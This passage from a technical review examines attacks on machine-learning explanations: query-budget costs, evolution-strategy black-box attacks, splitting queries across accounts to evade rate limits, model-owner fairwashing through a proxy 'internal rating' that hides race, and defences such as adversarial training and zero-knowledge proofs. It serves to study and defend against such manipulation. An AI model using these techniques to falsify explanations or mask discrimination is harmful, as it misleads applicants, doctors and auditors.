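A one-step attack can take more than one query. The attacker needs a prediction for the photograph, a prediction for each candidate picture and an explanation for the chosen candidate. With 50 candidates, that is about 52 queries, although the attacker can reuse the chosen cat picture on other photographs. This is still very few, and an attack with noise needs none. A minimum number of steps therefore wouldn't protect anyone when explanations are this fragile.

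### Getting more from a fixed budget

Two recent studies try to make attacks cheaper. Both target predictions, not explanations.

Hou and colleagues observed that a network's internal values change less and less as an attack proceeds, so much of the computation repeats earlier work. In their method, a layer updates its output only if its input has changed by more than a set threshold since the previous step. Otherwise, it reuses the old output. Because this reuse would normally break the calculation of gradients, the method uses approximate gradients instead. It produced stronger attacks than existing methods with equal computation. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing power can therefore do more as methods improve, even if GPUs don't. Nobody seems to have tried the method on explanations, where the approximation would also have to work when differentiated a second time.

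The same reduction in computation also helps defenders. Hou and colleagues estimate that standard adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. With their method, adversarial training reached similar results using 30% of its usual computation.

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, estimate how hard an image will be to attack before the attack begins. Their attacks make an object detector miss pedestrians. Let g be the margin by which the detector recognises a person, b the slope of the margin in the direction in which it falls fastest, and κ its curvature in that direction. The estimated distance r to the point where the person vanishes is the smaller solution of

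g − br + ½κr² = 0.

Computing it takes one gradient and one product of the Hessian with a vector, so it is much less work than an attack.

This is nearly the same equation as the one for the improved safe radius. The safe radius uses a proven limit on the curvature everywhere nearby, whereas Xu and colleagues measure the curvature at one point and in one direction. Their result is therefore an estimate, and they don't present it as a certificate. For the gap between income and savings in the two-feature model, with g = 0.6, b = 2.12 and κ = 0, the formula gives the correct distance of 0.283. In the cubic model, the gap's slope at the origin is zero, so there is no steepest direction and the method can't start.

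Their estimates correlated with the effort that several attack algorithms needed. Giving more steps to the harder images raised the success rate on a dataset of driving scenes by up to 5.8% and saved up to 11 iterations per image. On a harder dataset, it saved about two. At these prices, 11 iterations cost far less than a cent. Ranking the images by estimated difficulty may matter more than these savings, because an attacker who can choose among many images could pick the easiest ones without attacking any of them first.

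### Counting queries

An attacker without the model's weights must query the model, and queries are much scarcer than GPU time. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) used queries alone to attack saliency maps and four other gradient-based or propagation-based explanations. They allowed 50,000 queries for each pair of images, and each query returned the class probabilities and an explanation map.

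Their algorithm uses an evolution strategy. In each round it creates many noisy copies of the current image, queries the model on all of them, and scores each copy on how close its explanation is to the target and how little its predicted probabilities have changed. The average of the noise, weighted by these scores, approximates the gradient that a white-box attacker could compute directly. The objective is essentially the same as Dombrowski and colleagues', and the attack also imposed chosen explanations on images that looked almost unchanged. It needed about 33 times as many queries as the white-box attack needed steps, because each noisy copy gives only a little information about which way to move.

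On a network like VGG-16, a service can compute 50,000 saliency maps in about five minutes, so the attacker's main obstacles are the service's rate limits and prices. At one query per second, the attack takes 14 hours. At 1,000 queries a day, it takes 50 days, and at a cent per query, it costs $500. An attacker with several accounts can shorten the wait by splitting each round's queries among them, since those queries don't depend on one another.

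LIME and SHAP need many predictions for each explanation, typically 1,000 according to Wang and Jia. If a service returns only predictions, an attacker who wants 50,000 LIME explanations has to send 50 million queries. If the service also returns explanations, the attacker sends only 50,000 queries, and the service computes the predictions needed for each explanation. Offering explanations through an interface can therefore reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of about 1,000.

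Hiding explanations gives much less protection to small tabular models. With 16 features, an attacker can estimate a saliency map from 17 predictions by changing one feature at a time. The two-feature model is a quadratic with six coefficients, so an attacker can work out its entire formula from six exact scores. With the formula, the attacker can calculate the nearest flip by hand, or run the earlier attack's 61 steps to the same flip without any more queries.

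Explanations can also help an attacker copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack called AUTOLYCUS, which uses LIME and SHAP to choose its queries and then trains a copy on the answers. With 100 queries, it produced a close copy of a logistic regression on breast cancer data. This was a favourable case, and the copy would be of little use to someone who wants to change a saliency ranking, because no perturbation can change the ranking of a logistic regression. But the same approach worked with comparatively few queries on several other kinds of tabular model, including some whose rankings could change.

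A service can also charge more for suspicious queries than for ordinary ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) studies black-box attacks on predictions when some queries cost more than others. The table shows the median size of the perturbation that one standard attack on an ImageNet transformer had found by the time it spent its budget.

| Cost of an expensive query | Budget 1,000 | Budget 5,000 | Budget 15,000 |
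|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 70.4 | 34.7 | 18.2 |

With a budget of 15,000, raising the price from 2 to 100 made the perturbation about seven times larger, and so easier to notice. Limiting the attacker's effort therefore limits how small the perturbation can be, which is what a defender needs. But the paper's framework is meant to help attackers adapt to such prices, so a defender shouldn't rely on the figures for an attack that ignores them.

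None of these counts apply when the attacker is the model's owner, who receives queries instead of sending them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) devised such an attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. The owner trains a detector for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP send, then gives those inputs innocuous answers and real applicants biased decisions. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) tests a version of LIME that sends more realistic inputs, including against an owner who can train the detector on samples from the generator that produces them. In either case, the owner's main effort is training the detector once, after which it works for every applicant.

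### What the defender pays

The computing needed to defend a small network also costs little. Hahnemann and colleagues report training times of just over 90 seconds for ordinary adversarial training and about 600 seconds for the explanation-aware versions, apparently for one pass through the 40,000 training images. At $3 per GPU-hour, ten passes on two GPUs would cost about $1.50 for ordinary adversarial training and about $10 for the explanation-aware versions.

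The difference is mostly due to the attacks generated during training. Ordinary adversarial training used seven steps per image and attacked only the prediction. The explanation-aware versions used 200 steps, each of which also had to compute and differentiate an explanation. They also used larger batches, which make better use of the GPU, and the gap would have been wider without them.

These costs grow quickly with the size of the problem. Attacking each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs with 200 steps, at 12.4 milliseconds per step, would take about 880 GPU-hours, or $2,600, for one pass through the training set. The attacker still pays a cent for 1,000 steps against one photograph. R2ET would avoid the $2,600 expense because it doesn't attack its training examples.

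The main drawback of defending small models is that they lose 5 to 22 points of accuracy on unperturbed images. The original networks were right at least 91.6% of the time, and the three ordinary forms of adversarial training reduced this to between 74.6% and 79.8%. A lender or hospital would see this lower accuracy even on the great majority of cases, which nobody has attacked.

In return, the training gave strong protection. In one test, an attacker tried to make GradCAM highlight the square without changing the prediction. The attack failed on every image with all three ordinary methods, even though the attacker had the weights, tuned the attack to each model and ran it for 500 steps. Longer attacks would probably not have helped, because 500 steps is more than twice the 200 that an attack needed to level off on an undefended model. The training seems to have reduced what an attack can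 achieve within the budget, rather than slowing it down.

The attacks in training and testing used the same algorithm, projected gradient descent. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate robustness, since a model may learn to give that algorithm misleading gradients. The query-based attack by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues would be a good further test because it doesn't use gradients. Hahnemann and colleagues also say they don't know why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations so well.

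Their results for the explanation-aware versions were mixed. One version, trained on the attack with the square, still left 99.9% of explanations open to that attack, although the researchers say that their search for good settings was unsatisfactory in this case. Another version, X-TRADES, left only 0.2% open and kept an accuracy of 88.1%, about eight points higher than the best ordinary method, but took about six times as long to train. Its predictions remained easy to attack, but a defender worried only about explanations might prefer it. The overall verdict in favour of ordinary adversarial training is based on performance across all the attacks, including those on predictions.

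### When an iteration limit is real

A limit on iterations protects an explanation only if something outside the attacker's control enforces it, and a query limit is the clearest example. A service that allows 1,000 queries a day slows the evolution strategy to 50 days per image. But the same limit would do little against the single-step attack, which needs about 52 queries, or against someone who can copy the model with 100 queries.

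Real-time inputs can limit how many steps an attacker runs. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, enough for two steps against a saliency map at the speed assumed above, so an attacker who has to react to each frame can't run 1,000. But attackers can sometimes prepare a perturbation in advance. Xu and colleagues mention printed patches that stop detectors from recognising people under realistic viewing conditions, and an attacker can run the long optimisation for such a patch before the camera sees it.

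With very large models, the cost of each step starts to matter. Consider a language model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, and an input of 1,000 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵, and a step against a saliency map takes four times that. At 200 trillion operations per second per GPU, which is realistic for a large workload that keeps the GPU busy, each step takes 40 GPU-seconds. The weights alone fill about 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the attacker has to rent a cluster. A million steps would cost about $33,000, which would deter many attackers. A hundred steps would cost about $3 and a thousand about $33, so even here it's hard to imagine an attacker who can afford a hundred steps but not a thousand.

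## Which real adversaries the bounds describe

Attack steps take so little computation that the amount needed rarely determines whether someone attacks an explanation. That depends more on who would gain from a false explanation and what that person can change.

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, classify attacks by what the attacker can change: the input, the model, or the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. They also classify attacks by whether the attacker wants to alter, preserve or ignore the prediction, and likewise for the explanation. The table lists their four combinations of these goals and a fifth, explanation-only, from Hahnemann and colleagues, with a possible example of each.

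| Goal | Prediction | Explanation | Who might want this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Alter | Ignore | A phisher trying to pass a filter |
| Explanation-preserving | Alter | Preserve | An attacker hiding a wrong prediction |
| Prediction-preserving | Preserve | Alter | A lender hiding discrimination |
| Dual | Alter | Alter | An attacker planting a false reason for a wrong prediction |
| Explanation-only | Ignore | Alter | A saboteur who wants users to distrust a model |

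The distance bound, the step bounds and the smoothing certificates for explanations assume that the attacker changes the input to get a different explanation. They therefore don't cover the first two goals, or any attack that changes the model.

The bounds only partly cover dual attacks. If the predicted class changes from dog to cat, the explanation is now for a different prediction, so it may have to change. A guarantee that holds only while the class stays the same, such as the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues, doesn't apply, so the defender also needs a certificate for the prediction.

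### An outsider who alters inputs

Most of the theory is about an outsider who can change every feature of the input a little. Of the 31 entries in Noppel and Wressnegger's table of attacks, 16 change only the input. All the bounds on perturbations apply to this attacker, but what the attacker gains is less clear.

An attacker might target a saliency map that a doctor uses to decide where to take a biopsy. A false map could lead the doctor to the wrong place even if the model's diagnosis is right. But anyone able to tamper with the scan could probably do more harm by changing the diagnosis. Ordinary image noise can also change the map without any attacker.

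In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared an attack with natural noise, using ten explanation methods and eight networks on images of skin, retinas and chests. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2 units out of 255, kept the predicted class the same and ran for 100 steps on 100 images per method. For natural noise, they reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs or added speckle.

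The table shows some of their results for skin images. The measure is SSIM, which is 1 when two maps look identical and near 0 when they look very different. AttnLRP and LibraGrad are explanation methods for transformers.

| Explanation and network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
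| AttnLRP, ViT | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, ViT | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Only for GradCAM++ did the attack do more damage than all three kinds of noise. For AttnLRP it did less than any of them.

This doesn't mean that noise is worse than a determined attacker, because the noise did not have to stay within 2 units per pixel. The best perturbation within a budget is at least as damaging as any noise that fits within it. The attack also lowered the scores of the top features instead of minimising SSIM directly. Some of the noisy images received a different diagnosis, which may explain part of the change in their maps. ResNet50's accuracy fell from about 91% to 77% after JPEG compression and 73% after speckle. But lower contrast changed the AttnLRP maps more than the attack did, even though it hardly affected accuracy.

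A distance bound is useful to a hospital even if nobody attacks, because it also covers noise. A bound on attack steps doesn't help with noise, which isn't produced in steps.

### An applicant who can change some features

A loan applicant can move savings between accounts or misstate their income, but can't change their age. Noppel and Wressnegger represent this limit as a mask that marks which features the attacker controls.

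To adapt the distance bound to an applicant who can change only some features, the defender keeps only the entries for those features in the Hessian difference Hᵢ − Hⱼ. In the two-feature model of income and savings, both entries are 1.5. If the applicant can change only savings, the safe radius is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, instead of 0.283. One unit is $10,000, so the applicant would have to reduce savings by more than $4,000 to flip the ranking.

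That would also lower the model's score by more than 0.28, whereas an applicant wants a higher score. A refused applicant usually wants a true explanation, to know what to change before applying again. But if a loan officer reads the explanation alongside the application, the applicant might want to draw attention away from an overstated figure.

The perturbation would also be easier to notice. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, point out that imperceptible changes are mostly possible in images, while changes to tabular data may stand out. No bound takes into account that a lender can check a stated income against a payslip.

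### Hiding a wrong prediction

Some attackers want a model to make a mistake, such as classifying malware as harmless, without an analyst noticing. They can keep the explanation looking normal or plant a misleading one to waste the analyst's time. Repetto and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others, who changed the classification of medical images while keeping the explanation visually consistent.

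A stable explanation helps an attacker who wants it to look normal. Suppose the lender in the two-feature model approves loans at a score of 0.1, and an applicant has a score of 0. Overstating income by $1,000, or 0.1 units, raises the score to 0.1075 and gets the loan approved. This change is within the safe radius of 0.283, so the lender's own bound guarantees that income will still be the top feature in the explanation.

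Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that every robustness guarantee they define for explanations helps this kind of attacker. A defender could instead require the explanation to change visibly whenever the predicted class changes, but that would help a dual attacker, who wants the explanation to change.

The guarantees that protect the prediction work against both attackers. EnsembleSHAP also helps, because it exposes some of the altered features. The conflict may be milder in practice, because Hahnemann and colleagues found that adversarial training carried over well between five kinds of attack and between different target explanations. They conclude that a defender doesn't have to guess exactly what the attacker wants.

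### What attackers do

The evidence on real attackers mostly concerns attacks on predictions. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 webpages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

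However, the sample contained only pages that the detector found hard to classify. A successful gradient attack might have made the detector confident that a phishing page was safe, which would have kept that page out of the sample. The researchers say they can't prove that no attacker uses gradients, and they call for better forensic methods.

Real systems also have defences that the theory leaves out. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The detector responds with a delay, and attackers may not know that a machine-learning system is involved.

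The bounds also omit the attacker's time, which Apruzzese and colleagues argue may matter more than the number of queries. In a 2021 phishing contest, teams had to get past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an optimisation algorithm.

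*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that gradient attacks are impractical against them because outsiders can't access the model's gradients or query the system, and because the features constrain one another. But it relies on Apruzzese for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it is not independent evidence for that claim.

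*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested query-based attacks on commercial image classifiers in the cloud. Studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks did worse against the real services. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test such attacks.

Reports of attacks on real systems also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one group of cases, the attackers were academics who meant no harm, and it wasn't clear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

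These findings suggest that outsiders will seldom use gradients to attack explanations, especially since a phisher has no use for a false explanation unless an analyst reads it. We can learn little from them about companies that own their models. An owner already has the gradients, doesn't need to get past filters, and may have a legal duty to give explanations that it would prefer to control.

### The model owner

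A lender whose model discriminates may want to keep making the same decisions but give different reasons for them. Researchers call this fairwashing. Because the lender changes the model or the explanation system instead of the applicant's data, the bounds on input perturbations don't apply.

Researchers demonstrated several ways to do this within about two years. In 2019, Heo and colleagues showed that an owner could alter an image classifier so that the explanations for two classes were swapped, or so that every image received the same explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues kept the unfair model unchanged, trained a set of fairer models to imitate it, and took the explanation from the one whose predictions best matched those of the unfair model. Slack and colleagues' method of fooling LIME and SHAP, described earlier, also dates from 2019.

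In 2020, Anders and colleagues gave a general reason why such attacks are possible. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A model's owner can change how it behaves elsewhere in that space without affecting any real decision, but the gradient also depends on that behaviour.

A linear model shows how this works. Suppose that a lender's score is

income − 2r,

where r is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. The saliency scores are 1 for income and −2 for race. The lender now adds an "internal rating" q to its records, which always equals income + r, and rewrites the score as

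3 × income − 2q.

Every applicant gets exactly the same score as before, but the saliency score for race is now zero.

The new explanation is misleading but robust. Because the model is linear, no attack can flip the ranking, so the safe radius is infinite and randomized smoothing would certify the result.

Anders and colleagues proposed a defence that removes the part of an explanation along directions in which real data never vary. In this example, income + r − q is zero for every applicant, so the defence removes the part of the gradient in that direction. Both versions of the model then give 1.33 for income, −1.67 for race and −0.33 for the internal rating, so race is again the largest in absolute value. Noppel and Wressnegger note that the defence works against altered models because it depends only on the data. An outside auditor would therefore need trustworthy data, which the lender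 may not provide.

Later attacks combined changes to the model and the input. Goethals and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Slack and others in which a slight change to the input gives members of a chosen group an easier way to reverse a decision, while the model looks fair to auditors. In another attack, by Noppel and others, the model gives normal explanations until the input contains a trigger, then reverses which regions look important. Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no study that had examined in depth how to detect models altered in these ways.

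### When the two sides have opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that an owner doesn't even need to tamper with the model. A separate method produces post-hoc explanations after the model has made its decision. These explanations can be useful when everyone has the same goal, such as finding bugs in the model. But a bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a reason to choose an explanation that makes this hard.

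According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank can nearly always find one, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose:

- **The explanation method.** Four methods gave very different feature attributions for the same person and the same model.
- **The method's settings.** LIME's results, for example, depend on how many variations of the input it tries and how widely they spread.
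- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.
- **The reference data.** SHAP compares each person with a reference group. In a small artificial example, changing the group moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

In the notation of the attacker's problem, δ is zero in all four cases. The bank changes the explanation I or the model behind it, but the bounds limit only what an attacker can do by changing δ.

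Goethals and colleagues give a similar example for counterfactual explanations. They ran ten algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. DiCE changed only the figure for other investments, while SEDC changed only the entry for a bank account. A lender could bring any of the 14 features into the explanation by switching algorithms.

A lender can also rerun a randomized method such as LIME until it gets an explanation it likes. If race appears in 90% of the explanations, the lender needs ten runs on average to get one without it. Each of these explanations is technically correct. The choice may not be deliberate, since Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers chose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference.

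An examiner could check the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues argue that being able to check them makes them redundant. Checking whether an explanation fits the model requires querying it, and anyone who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly. An examiner who also sees the source code and training data can rule out crude manipulation, but still can't show that the bank chose the wrong explanation, because there is no correct one to compare it with. An examiner who can't query the model themselves faces the lower bounds on data described earlier.

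Direct tests can also mislead. In the linear example, an examiner who changes only the race entry on an application sees no change in the score, because the internal rating stays fixed. An examiner who compares real applicants with equal incomes sees the difference of 2. Bordt and colleagues suggest measuring fairness on a dataset of the examiner's choice. This would expose the lender if the examiner knows how to calculate the internal rating.

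They say that if society is unwilling to give owners this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models and use simpler ones that people can read directly. They expected simpler models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this with an adversary. The linear example gives some reason for doubt, because its formula is very easy to read and still hides race in the internal rating. A careful reader would, however, ask what that rating contains.

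### Replies to the argument

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) responds to an earlier critique of post-hoc explanations by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. It argues that explanations of single decisions can reveal patterns that a global summary would miss, and that researchers should test and refine them, much as scientists have learned to manage human bias. This is a good argument for using them in science, a use Bordt and colleagues already accept, but it doesn't help an applicant whose bank doesn't want to refine its explanations.

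*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is closer to their position. It points out that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model, and that a different system built that approximation using different logic.

The most direct reply is to use cryptography to limit what the owner can do, as *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends the applicant an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model while keeping the weights secret.

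The system also prevents the bank from rerunning LIME to get an explanation it prefers. The bank commits to one random number, the applicant supplies another, and the two numbers together determine which variations of the input LIME uses. The bank either commits to LIME's settings in advance or makes them public.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on neural networks and random forests, using three standard datasets and a server with 64 processors. For neural networks with standard LIME, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it.

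This removes several of the choices that worry Bordt and colleagues, because the bank can no longer switch models, methods or settings after seeing an application. But the bank still chooses which model to commit to, and it could choose 3 × income − 2q. LIME varies each feature independently, so it would give race a weight of about zero, and the applicant would receive a valid proof that the bank had calculated this explanation correctly.
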